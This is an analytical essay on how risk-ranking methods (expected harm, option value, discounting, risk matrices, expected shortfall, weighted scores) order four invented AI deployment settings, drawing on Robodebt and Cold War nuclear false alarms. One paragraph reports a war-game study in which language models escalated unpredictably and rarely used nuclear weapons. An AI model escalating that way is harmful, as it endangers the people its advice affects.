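A fails once a year and does 50 harm units of damage, of which 5 are permanent and 45 are later reversed. B fails 0.2 times a year and does 400 units, of which 300 are permanent and 100 are reversed. Their expected harms per year are:

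A: 1 × (5 + 45c) = 5 + 45c

B: 0.2 × (300 + 100c) = 60 + 20c

A and B are equal when 25c = 55, so A ranks higher only if c is more than 2.2. That would make losing something and getting it back more than twice as bad as losing it forever, which is absurd. B therefore ranks above A for any reasonable weight, so two people who disagree about how much reversed harm matters can still agree on the order.

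If an auditor stops B after one of its three years, the harm from each failure falls to a third and B's expected harm falls to 20 + 6.7c. A and B now have equal expected harm when c is about 0.39, so someone who thinks a reversed harm is half as bad as a permanent one would put A first, and someone who thinks it is a quarter as bad would put B first.

| Auditor stops B after | B's expected harm a year | A ranks higher if c is above |
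|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 + 1.7c | 0 |
| 6 months | 10 + 3.3c | 0.12 |
| 1 year | 20 + 6.7c | 0.39 |
| 2 years | 40 + 13.3c | 1.1 |
| Never (full 3 years) | 60 + 20c | 2.2 |

How long the auditor takes settles the order at both ends of the table. If the auditor takes two years or more, B ranks first for any weight c up to 1. If the auditor needs only three months, A ranks first as long as reversed harm gets any weight at all. The value of c matters mainly in between, where an office that plans annual audits would probably fall. Robodebt suggests that the time taken to act on an audit's findings counts as well as the audit's planned date.

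The result also depends on the other figures. If A failed twice a year, its expected harm would be 10 + 90c, and the turning point against an unreviewed B would fall from 2.2 to 0.71. If A's owners, like Knight, recovered nothing, its expected harm would be 50 units a year. An unreviewed B would still rank above A, but a B that an auditor stopped after a year would rank below it.

The calculation also uses the same c for both settings, which is doubtful. An investor whose trade the exchange cancels the same evening suffers much less than a claimant who waits four years for a refund. If c is 0.05 for the trading losses and 0.5 for the benefits, A's expected harm is 7.25 units a year. B's is 23.3 even if an auditor stops it after a year, so B ranks first again. The weight should probably rise with how long people wait for repair and how much they need the money in the meantime.

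### Option value

So far, irreversible harm has counted for more only because it lasts. Economists have another reason to avoid irreversible steps, which is that people may later learn something that makes them want to change course. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, developed this argument independently. A typical case is deciding whether to build on a wilderness before anyone knows how valuable it will be. Builders who wait can still start next year, but if they start now and regret it, nobody can restore the wilderness. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called option value, or quasi-option value in this literature.

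Suppose a benefits office is deciding whether to replace its caseworkers with an AI system. In each of two periods, the system would prevent 20 harm units if it is sound and cause 14 if it is flawed. The two cases are equally likely, so the average gain is 3 units per period. By the second period, the office will know from other offices' experience whether the system is sound.

| Decision | First period | Second period | Total |
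|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Wait, but ignore what the office learns | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Wait, and adopt only if the system is sound | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Adopt now, and drop the system if it is flawed | 3 | 10 | 13 |

If the office has dismissed its caseworkers and cannot rehire them, adopting now is worth 6 units and waiting is worth 10. Waiting would be worth only 3 if the office could not use what it learns in the meantime, so the option value is 7 units. An analyst who left it out would wrongly recommend adoption. If the office instead keeps enough caseworkers to go back, adopting now is worth 13 and is the best choice. Whether the office should adopt now therefore depends on whether it can reverse the step, even though the system and its chance of being flawed are the same in both cases.

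Delay can also be irreversible. If the system is sound, each period of waiting allows 20 units of harm that cannot be prevented later. The example already includes this loss, and the expected loss rises with the chance that the system is sound. If that chance were 80 percent instead of 50, adopting now would be worth 26.4 units and waiting only 16, even if adoption could not be reversed. Waiting is better when the chance is below about 58 percent. Option value is therefore one consideration among others, and adopting an irreversible system can still be the better choice.

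Waiting also has no option value if the office learns nothing in the meantime. The example assumes that other offices try the system first. If every office waits, none of them learns whether the system works, and adopting now is worth 6, compared with 3 for waiting. A small trial with the caseworkers still in place would usually be better than a general delay.

The argument gives clearer advice about stopping a system that is already running, because a pause is often reversible. The exchange resumed trading after five seconds. The Australian government could have suspended Robodebt at the end of 2016, checked whether averaging was lawful, and then raised any valid debts. This would have delayed the recovery of genuine overpayments, but the harm from lost deterrence was probably small, since the royal commissioner found on the evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule (Tasmanian Times, *Report*,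 2023). If the critics were right, as they turned out to be, any harm to claimants' health from continuing the scheme would be permanent.

Pausing is not always the cautious choice. If the crew in C switches off its battery during a real attack, the people it defends may die. Both stopping and continuing are irreversible here, so the crew has to compare the expected deaths from each. The case for keeping options open is strongest where a mistake would leave people no later chance to use what they had learned, as in D.

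Option value also depends on the decision as well as the setting, so it would be wrong to add a fixed amount for it to every irreversible harm in a ranking. B's expected harm already includes its 300 units of lasting harm, and that figure is the same whether or not the office has a later choice to protect.

### Discounting

Economists usually give future costs and benefits less weight than present ones, so the later effects of a permanent harm count for less. At a discount rate of r a year, one unit of harm t years from now counts as 1/(1 + r)ᵗ units today. At 3.5 percent, long the standard rate in British government appraisals, 1,000 deaths a century from now count as about 32 deaths today, and at 7 percent they count as about one.

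A permanent harm often continues as yearly losses, and discounting shrinks the later ones most. At a discount rate of r, one unit of harm a year forever adds up to 1/r units, or about 29 at 3.5 percent and 14 at 7 percent. Without discounting, the sum would be infinite. Discounting therefore makes permanent harms comparable with temporary ones, but the size of a permanent harm then depends on the chosen rate.

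The discount rate can reverse the order of A and B. Suppose B's 300 units of lasting harm consist of 10 units a year for 30 years, as claimants live with poorer health and lower incomes. A's losses happen within minutes, so discounting leaves them unchanged. For simplicity, suppose it also leaves unchanged the part of B's harm that people later reverse.

| Discount rate | B's lasting harm per failure | B's expected harm a year | A ranks higher if c is above |
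|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 60 + 20c | 2.2 |
| 3.5% | 184 | 36.8 + 20c | 1.27 |
| 7% | 124 | 24.8 + 20c | 0.79 |

At a 7 percent discount rate, someone who counts a reversed harm as nine-tenths as bad as a permanent one would rank the trading agent first, even with no auditor for B. Because the order can change with the rate even when the settings stay the same, an analyst who discounts should report the order at more than one rate.

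There are good reasons to discount money. Someone who has to pay $100 in ten years can set aside less than that now and earn interest. Future people may also be richer, so a given sum may matter less to them. Neither reason applies in the same way to health or lives, because lives can't earn interest and a person who dies in 2056 loses as much as one who dies today. It is reasonable to discount for the chance that a future harm never happens, unless the likelihood estimate already includes that chance, in which case the discount would count it twice.

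### Britain's separate assessments

The British government largely avoids weighing fast harms against slow ones by assessing them separately. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are distinct events such as floods, power cuts and cyberattacks. Officials describe a reasonable worst case for each and place it on a matrix of likelihood and impact. Since July 2025, a separate public document, the Chronic Risks Analysis, has covered chronic risks, which are continuing problems that wear down the economy, society or national security, usually over a longer time.

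Separate lists suit the way governments respond. A power cut requires generators and an emergency plan, while antimicrobial resistance requires many years of research and changes in how doctors prescribe. The people working on either problem do not need a value for c. However, a finance minister dividing money between the two does need one, and separate lists do not help with that choice.

The 2023 edition of the register classed AI as a chronic risk, although it acknowledged that advances in AI also affect acute risks. It gave disinformation and reduced economic competitiveness as examples of possible harm, and had no separate acute scenario for an AI system going out of control. The Chronic Risks Analysis also covers AI. The register's acute risks included technological failures at a major retail bank and in the infrastructure of financial markets, so a much larger version of the failure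 in A might appear there whether or not AI had caused it.

Under this division, A would be an acute risk and B a chronic one, and nobody would have to rank them against each other. But the categories mostly reflect how quickly harm builds up, so B would be chronic whether an auditor checked it every month or never. The harm B does depends on how quickly somebody stops it.

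## The expected harm of a false nuclear alarm

Test setting D, an AI system that advises officers on nuclear early warning, ranks first under some methods and last under others. It ranks first by expected harm only if its failures start a war once in a million years, and nobody has observed such a war. The closest evidence comes from Cold War warning systems that falsely reported nuclear attacks. Those systems did not use AI in today's sense, but their failures show how a false warning arises and what can stop it.

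### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian headquarters for missile warning, showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, explains that software simulating an attack had somehow passed from a test into the live display. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

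By one insider's account, a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report about 250 missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from calling Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, says that six minutes passed before satellite data failed to confirm the attack. Some details are unsettled, since the group's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates Brzezinski's call to June 1980.

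The alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty chip worth 46 cents. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain that NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the numbers of missiles. On 3 June the chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random. The Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles from submarines and, 18 seconds later, many more. The duty officer there had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any sign of an attack, so the crews went to their planes and started the engines.

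Within minutes, officers at all the command posts concluded that the data were false. No satellite or radar had detected a launch, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different numbers. But ending the alert took longer. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum to Carter, reports that the incident lasted about 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile. When engineers ran the system in the same configuration three days later to find the fault, the error returned and the crews started their engines again.

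Forden, Podvig and Postol (*False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000) think that sunlight set off the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 when it reflected off high clouds above a US missile base and looked like rocket flames to a satellite. The satellite's designers had chosen a very low viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted light. But near the equinox, the sun, the base and the satellite lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight at the satellite, and the system reported five launches.

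Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command of the warning centre, had about 10 minutes to decide, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. Ground radars would detect incoming warheads only later, perhaps 15 minutes before they landed. Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles, and took no action.

Neither of the safeguards that worked in 1979 and 1983 would have worked in the other case. In 1979, the simulated attack was large enough to be believable, but independent sensors showed that it was not real. In 1983, Petrov had no second sensor that could settle the matter in time, and he judged the alarm false because the reported attack was implausibly small. If the satellite had reported 500 launches, the same reasoning would have suggested a real attack.

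Sources disagree about how close these alarms came to causing war. Hart and Goldwater insist that the United States was in no way close to war in June 1980, because sending crews to their bombers was a precaution and an attack would have required many further steps. The GAO, which audits for the US Congress, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false messages nearly caused an international crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that officials might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if relations had been worse. Forden and colleagues call the 1983 alarm nearly disastrous, but add that it is unclear who had the authority to launch. Soviet forces were probably organised to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and several levels of command stood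 above Petrov, so a wrong decision by one officer would not necessarily have started a war.

### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), whose work Touzet and colleagues summarise, describe a risk by three things: a scenario, how likely it is, and its consequences. An analyst lists as many scenarios as seem relevant and can then add up the products:

expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + p₃ × s₃ + …

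Each p is the yearly probability of a scenario and each s is its severity. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep the whole list of scenarios, because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance add the same amount to the sum whenever their products p × s are equal.

For D, the scenario has three steps. The system produces a false warning, the officers fail to dismiss it, and their leaders launch. The yearly probability of war is therefore:

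false warnings a year × chance that officers believe one × chance that leaders then launch

The record gives some idea of how often false warnings occur. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences that US command posts held to evaluate warnings from January 1979 to June 1980:

| Type of conference | Number |
|---|---|
| Routine | 3,703 |
| To evaluate a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment, with senior commanders | 4 |
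| Missile attack, with the president | 0 |

Two of the four threat assessment conferences resulted from false data inside the computers, one from a falling rocket body and one from a Soviet training launch. The GAO lists a fifth, for 6 June 1980. Four in 18 months is about 2.7 a year. At that rate, one war in a million years would mean that only one conference in 2.7 million ended in a launch. Four conferences are far too few to establish a rate that low. Even if half of all such conferences went on to involve the president, there would be a 6 percent chance that four in a row did not.

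The longer record narrows the estimate of the yearly probability only a little. In 1960, NORAD's radar in Greenland misidentified echoes from the moon as missiles, so false alarms have been occurring for at least 66 years without an accidental nuclear war. The table shows how likely 66 years without such a war would be for different yearly probabilities.

| Yearly probability of accidental war | Chance of 66 quiet years | Expected harm a year (harm units) |
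|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 52% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.3% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 100 |

The quiet years are some evidence against a probability of 1 in 100. But they are almost equally likely at 1 in 10,000 and at 1 in a million, so they hardly help to choose between those two, even though the expected harm differs a hundredfold. The record also covers older warning systems, whereas D is about a system that relies on AI advice. Engineers have since fixed the known causes of false alarms. NORAD moved its software tests to a separate site, which cost $16 million, and changed the format of its test messages.

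Multiplying the three steps is also risky because they depend on one another. Suppose there is one false warning a year. In calm times, officers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of believing it, and leaders who receive it have a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching. In a crisis, which is 1 percent of the time, both chances are 1 in 10. The average chance at each step is about 1 in 500, and multiplying the averages gives a war about once in 250,000 years. Calculating the risk separately for calm and crisis gives the correct figure of about once in 10,000 years. War is more likely than the averages suggest because officers and leaders are both more likely to err at the same time. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

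### What AI could change

AI might reduce the number of false warnings. By 2000, according to Forden and colleagues, Russia had more than 15 years of data on natural phenomena that confuse its satellites. Software trained on such data would probably recognise sunlight on clouds. It would be less reliable with causes that nobody has recorded, and in 1983 sunlight on clouds was one of these. There is also no recording of a real mass attack, so developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, like the one that appeared on live screens in 1979.

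The effect on officers is harder to predict. In June 1980 the fault was obvious partly because the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. If an AI system merged all the data into one fluent assessment and sent it to every post, those clues could disappear. But software that compared every sensor within seconds could have saved most of the six minutes that passed in 1979, about as long as a president would have to decide.

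Simulations give some evidence about the last step. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models act for invented countries in a war game. All five showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases the models used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and a war game is weak evidence of how leaders would treat a model's advice in a real crisis.

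There seem to be no public figures on how AI affects any of the three steps in a working early-warning system, and governments have good reasons to keep such figures secret. It is therefore uncertain whether AI makes war from a false alarm more or less likely overall. For example, an AI adviser that removed 90% of false warnings but made officers ten times as likely to believe the rest would leave the probability of war unchanged.

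### Expected harm in the four settings

If recovered losses are counted in full, expected harm is 50 harm units a year for the trading agent (A), 80 for the benefits system (B), 15 for the air-defence system (C) and 100 for D.

The figures for A, B and C might be wrong by a factor of two or three. D's could be wrong by far more. If its probability lies anywhere from one in 100 million to one in 10,000, its place in the ranking changes completely:

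| Yearly probability of war in D | D's expected harm a year | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | B, A, C, D |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | B, A, C, D |
| 1 in a million | 100 | D, B, A, C |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | D, B, A, C |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | D, B, A, C |

An analyst who has to give one number will be tempted to use the middle estimate, which is 100. But expected harm is a mean, and the mean is much higher. If every order of magnitude in the range is equally likely, the mean is:

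(10,000 − 1) / ln(10,000) ≈ 1,086

That is eleven times the middle estimate. About 90 percent of it comes from the top quarter of the range, where the probability is above one in 100,000. On this view D ranks first by a wide margin, although there is a 29 percent chance that it belongs in last place.

Using the mean is correct for a ranking by expected harm, but it makes the result depend on the upper end of the range, where there is least evidence. Raising the upper limit tenfold, from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, increases the mean to about 8,700, while lowering the lower limit tenfold reduces it only to about 870. An analyst should therefore explain the choice of upper limit with particular care, and report both the mean and how often each setting ranks first across the range.

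### Scenarios that stop too early

Severity can also have a tail. D assumes that a nuclear war kills 100 million people. Suppose there is also a one in 10 million yearly chance of a larger war that ruins harvests around the world and kills 2 billion. The larger war adds 200 units a year, twice as much as the first scenario. An analyst who considered only a "reasonable worst case", as the British government does in its risk register, might leave it out as too extreme and miss two-thirds of the total.

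The remedy is to add the worse scenarios with their own, lower probabilities. Each addition is more speculative than the last, and one can always imagine something worse, although deaths, at least, cannot exceed the number of people alive.

### When the calculation may be wrong

A low probability may also come from a mistaken argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, this is only its chance if their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then:

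P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance of both is one in a million, which makes the overall probability just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of the argument being flawed.

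The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. A mistake can lie in the underlying theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the arithmetic. In the case of the Soviet satellite, the model was at fault. The designers understood infrared light well enough but did not foresee that clouds could reflect sunlight at that angle.

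Extremely small probability estimates are the least informative, because the chance that somebody has made a mistake is much larger than the estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 analysis of how courts could handle such risks, quotes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk about disasters from particle physics.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the estimate of one in a million for D rests on a flawed argument, and that the yearly chance of war is one in 1,000 if it does. The overall probability then rises to about 1.1 in 100,000, and the expected harm rises from 100 to about 1,100 units.

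The objection that the true probability could just as well be lower holds for ordinary risks, as Ord and colleagues agree, but an estimate already close to zero has far more room to rise than to fall. A stronger objection is that the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is itself a guess. If that chance were one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, D's expected harm would be about 200 instead of 1,100.

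Ord and colleagues recommend looking for a second, independent argument. If two independent arguments support an estimate of one in a million, and each has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. D's expected harm then falls back to about 110. Two analyses that rely on the same sensor data or the same assumptions about human behaviour would not count as independent.

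### Averages from heavy-tailed records

Averaging a hazard's past harms works badly, even over a long record, when the harms have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. For example, a hazard that does 10 units of harm in a normal year and 100,000 in one year out of 1,000 has a true mean of about 110 units a year. But a 100-year record has about a 90 percent chance of containing no extreme year, and its average would then be 10.

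Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The larger ones fit a power law in which the probability of a war with x battle deaths is proportional to x to the power of −1.53. If nothing limits the size of a war, this distribution has an infinite mean, so the average number of deaths per war never converges, however long the record.

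Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found a similarly heavy tail in 565 conflicts over two thousand years. The true mean must be finite because a war cannot kill more than the world's population. They therefore transformed the data to remove this upper limit, fitted a curve to the tail, and transformed the result back. For conflicts with at least 145,000 casualties, scaled to today's population, the estimated mean was 36.9 million, about twice the recorded average of 17.7 million. At other thresholds the ratio ranged from 1.85 to 2.88. Taleb's later book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), gives a ratio of three or more.

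These estimates depend on events larger than any in the data, and on how the analyst prepares the data. Scaling deaths to today's population has an especially large effect. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, the Second World War killed about 73 million people, which scales up to about 230 million. The Three Kingdoms wars in third-century China killed about 38 million, but this was 19 percent of everyone alive, so it scales up to 1.35 billion.

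Clauset rejects such scaling for his model because it assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. Cirillo and Taleb also warn that scaling inflates past conflicts. They used it mainly so that others could compare their results with earlier work. With unscaled data, they found the record understated the mean by a factor of 1.6 to 7.5.

Both studies, using different methods, conclude that the decades since 1945 do not prove that large wars have become less likely. In Clauset's model, a war as deadly as the Second World War has a 43 percent chance of happening in any century. The relative peace since 1945 would have to last about another hundred years to be statistically distinguishable from luck. The 43 percent figure mostly covers wars that governments chose to start, so it cannot replace the estimate for D.

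### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that a heavy tail can make an expected loss infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. People have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so extreme outcomes remain too likely to ignore. If welfare also falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, society should in theory give up almost everything to reduce the danger slightly.

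A simpler example shows how expected harm can be infinite. Suppose a harm of 2 units has a probability of 1/2, a harm of 4 has 1/4, a harm of 8 has 1/8, and so on. Each outcome adds one unit to the expected harm, so the total grows without limit if the series never ends.

Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the loss of welfare has no limit. The second condition is hard to accept, since people take small risks of death for modest benefits whenever they drive to a shop. Weitzman agreed that an analyst could set a limit on the loss, but thought the answer would then depend heavily on the limit chosen.

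In a ranking that counts deaths, the harm can't exceed the world's population. In the simple example, 33 doublings are enough to pass 8 billion, so the expected harm is about 33 units rather than infinite. Doubling the population would add only one unit. With a heavier tail, this limit would matter much more, because the largest harms would make up most of the sum.

### Expected shortfall

An analyst who cares mainly about disasters can use expected shortfall, which is the mean harm in the worst cases, such as the worst 1 percent of years. Cirillo and Taleb note that the average size of wars above a threshold is the same kind of measure.

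| Setting | Mean of all years | Mean of the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|
| A. Trading agent | 50 | 222 |
| B. Benefits-scoring system | 80 | 848 |
| C. Air-defence system | 15 | 223 |
| D. Nuclear early warning | 100 | 10,000 |

The table counts all the harm from a failure in the year it begins. In their worst years, A fails four or five times and B usually fails twice. For D, the worst 1 percent of a million years is 10,000 years, and one of them contains a war that kills 100 million people, so the mean over those years is 10,000 deaths a year.

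Under expected shortfall, D's figure is nearly twelve times B's instead of a quarter larger, and C rises from far below A to level with it. The measure suits a government that could absorb many small losses but not one very large one. However, someone has to choose the share of years, with no obvious reason to prefer 1 percent to 5 percent. The measure also still requires an estimate of D's probability. If that were one in 100 million, D's figure would be 100 and D would come last again.

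### Domination by tiny probabilities

All these corrections tend to raise the rank of rare catastrophes. One objection is that a setting could then rank high just because somebody had imagined an extreme disaster for it. Suppose somebody suggests that an AI system for school timetables has a one in 10 million chance each year of causing human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, its expected harm is 800 units a year, eight times D's. It would rank below C, the air-defence system, only if the probability were less than about one in 500 million, and no test could show that it was that low.

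Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises an enormous but extremely unlikely reward in return. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper on assessing risks in public, considers it as an objection to the principle that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. It replies that the objection hardly matters for AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. That is a fair defence of studying AI risk in general, but it doesn't help to compare the timetabling system with D.

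One could instead ignore every probability below a cutoff. This would remove the timetabling system, but a cutoff of one in 100,000 would also remove D. Using a cutoff would also let a provider hide a risk by splitting it into many small ones, each below the cutoff.

A better reply is to ask for a causal route to the catastrophe. For D, every step except the last has happened before. Systems have raised false alarms, officers have put forces on alert, and officials have prepared to call the president. Nobody can describe a comparable route from school timetables to extinction. Without one, we have no more reason to think that using the system would cause a catastrophe than that abandoning it would, so the two possibilities roughly cancel out. Asking for a route gives analysts a reason not to assign every imaginable disaster the same small probability, though it does not produce an exact figure.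 It could still lead them to dismiss a real danger whose route nobody has worked out yet.

### Estimates of AI risk

Quantifying AI risk is difficult for the same reasons, and there is less evidence to work with. Touzet and colleagues found that most public estimates measure what a model can do, such as its performance in cybersecurity tests. They argue that such a score is only an input to a risk estimate, because it doesn't show who would misuse the model, against what target, or how much damage would follow. Published scenarios also tend to cover one kind of risk at a time and often leave out some of the steps between the danger and the harm. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured expert judgement, combined with simulations that track how the steps depend on one another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* attributes the field's lack of a stable scientific consensus to the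 pace of technical change.

The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues puts the five-year chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 percent, or about 4.7 percent a year. The expected harm depends heavily on which of the survey's anchors for "catastrophic" one uses. A million deaths gives about 47,000 units a year, while 100 billion dollars of damage gives about 470. Both are minimum figures, since a catastrophe could be larger than either anchor.

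Forecasters also disagree about the probabilities. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report a tournament in which AI experts gave a median chance of 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38 percent. Both figures are medians, so they may understate the mean for the same reason that the middle estimate does for D. They also cover AI as a whole, so comparing a stock exchange with a missile battery would require a separate estimate for each.

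## Why the rankings disagree

The rankings in this table all start from the same invented figures for the four test settings, and no two of them agree.

| Method | Order | Size of the harm | Probability | Speed | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military matrix | A, B and C tied, then D | Top category starts at 1 harm unit | Five levels | Not counted | Perhaps A and B |
| Risk priority number | B, C, A, D | Ten grades | Ten grades | Not counted | Nothing |
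| NVIDIA's hazard score | C, A, B, D | Not counted | Four grades | Added to duration | Nothing |
| OpenAI's five criteria | None, or D alone | Minimum, no maximum | Not counted | One of two ways to pass | Outcomes possible without AI |
| EU AI Act | B alone | No formula | No formula | Not counted | A, C and D |
| Expected harm | D, B, A, C | Harm units | Failures a year | Limits intervention | Nothing |
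| Expected harm, permanent only | D, B, C, A | Lasting harm units | Failures a year | Limits intervention | Nothing |

Of the five complete orders, two put D, the nuclear early-warning system, first and three put it last. The three methods that put it last all limit or ignore the size of the harm, so they shouldn't be counted as three separate votes.

### One choice at a time

Starting from expected harm and changing one thing at a time shows why the rankings differ. A cap on severity is enough to move D from first place to last. D's expected harm is 100 million units times one in a million, or 100 units. If the highest severity an analyst can record is below 15 million units, D's expected harm falls below 15 units and it ranks behind C, the air-defence system. The military matrix in effect caps severity at one unit. With that cap and exact frequencies, the settings would rank A, B, C, D,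 in order of how often they fail.

The matrix ties A, B and C because its top probability level includes everything from 0.1 upwards. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One loses ten pounds once a week, and the other loses an ounce at a time but 52.5 pounds a week in total. Both arguably get the top frequency grade, so the first ranks higher even though it loses less fuel. Coarse steps alone would not put D last. If severity had no cap and every setting had the lowest frequency in its level, the order would be D, B, C, A.

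The risk priority number also caps severity, and its detection score then determines the order of the other three. B, the benefits system, is first only because its errors are hard to notice. Without the detection score, A and C would tie at 45 and B would follow at 42.

In NVIDIA's score, speed has the largest effect on A, the trading agent. Without the grade for speed of onset, B and C would tie for first, D would be third and A last. In the expected-harm calculation, speed matters only because it limits how much harm somebody can prevent. If an auditor stops B after one year, its expected harm falls from 80 to about 27 units a year, and the order becomes D, A, B, C. Speed can put A above B in both methods, but in NVIDIA's it does so even when nobody audits the benefits office.

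The results for OpenAI and the EU depend mostly on scope. Without its exclusions, the severity-first reading of the EU AI Act would give the same order as permanent expected harm. The two versions of expected harm differ only in how they order A and C, because A's owners recover most of what they lose.

### Weights and the range of a scale

Many organisations combine criteria in a weighted sum, as the US Army matrix does with its weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Such weights have no meaning until somebody states the range of each scale. In the next table, A and B get 0 to 100 points each for frequency and severity, and the two criteria have equal weights. For frequency, 100 points means one failure a year, while for severity it means 400 harm units in the first version and 1,000 in the second.

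| Setting | Frequency | Severity (up to 400) | Average | Severity (up to 1,000) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Trading agent | 100 | 12.5 | 56.25 | 5 | 52.5 |
| B. Benefits-scoring system | 20 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 30 |

B ranks first on the shorter severity scale and A ranks first on the longer one, though neither setting has changed. Each point on the longer scale stands for 2.5 times as much harm, so severity needs 2.5 times as much weight relative to frequency. With that correction, B scores 34.3 and A scores 32.1, so B ranks first again.

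British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, therefore warns against setting weights by importance alone. Safety matters a great deal to someone buying a family car, but it should get little weight if all the cars on offer are about equally safe. The guidance recommends "swing weighting", in which the group first finds the criterion where the gap between the best and worst option matters most, gives that gap a weight of 100, and weights the other gaps relative to it.

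People find it hard to adjust their weights when the range of a criterion changes. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reviews experiments that measured this adjustment on an index where 1 is the full correction and 0 is none. The average was 0.34 in two of the studies. Monat also gives an example with three cars whose prices differ by only 200 dollars. If a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and stretches that gap over the whole scale, the cheapest car wins easily, although it is the worst or joint worst on everything else. Monat prefers to fix the ends of each scale in advance, based on the decision-maker's experience, so that they don't depend on which options are available.

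### Rank reversal from an added option

When the options being compared set the range of the scale, adding an option can reverse the order of two others. The best-documented case is the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare options two at a time and the method turns their answers into shares, which in its original form add up to 1 on each criterion. Mazurek and Calvo (2025) report in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* that Belton and Gear found a new option can change the order of the old ones even if it is clearly inferior or nearly identical to one of them.

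The benefits office can illustrate this. Suppose an analyst gives A and B shares of the total frequency and the total severity, averages the two, and then adds a second benefits office identical to the first:

| Settings compared | A | B | Second B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.47 | 0.53 | – |
| A, B and an identical office | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The two offices now split the large share of severity that was previously B's alone, so each ranks below the trading agent. If a country opened a second faulty office, benefits systems would move down its list of risks.

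A later version of the method divides each score by the highest score on that criterion instead of by the total. Adding a second office then makes no difference, because the highest score stays the same. But adding D would still swap the ranks of A and B. D is so severe that the severity scores of A and B would shrink to nearly zero, leaving A with an average of 0.5 and B with 0.1.

Saaty and Vargas, whom Mazurek and Calvo cite, defended some reversals by arguing that a new option can change the context of a decision. That may be true for a shopper who learns about the market from a new product. It is hard to see how it applies to hazards, because how much harm a trading agent does compared with a benefits office doesn't depend on whether a nuclear warning system exists.

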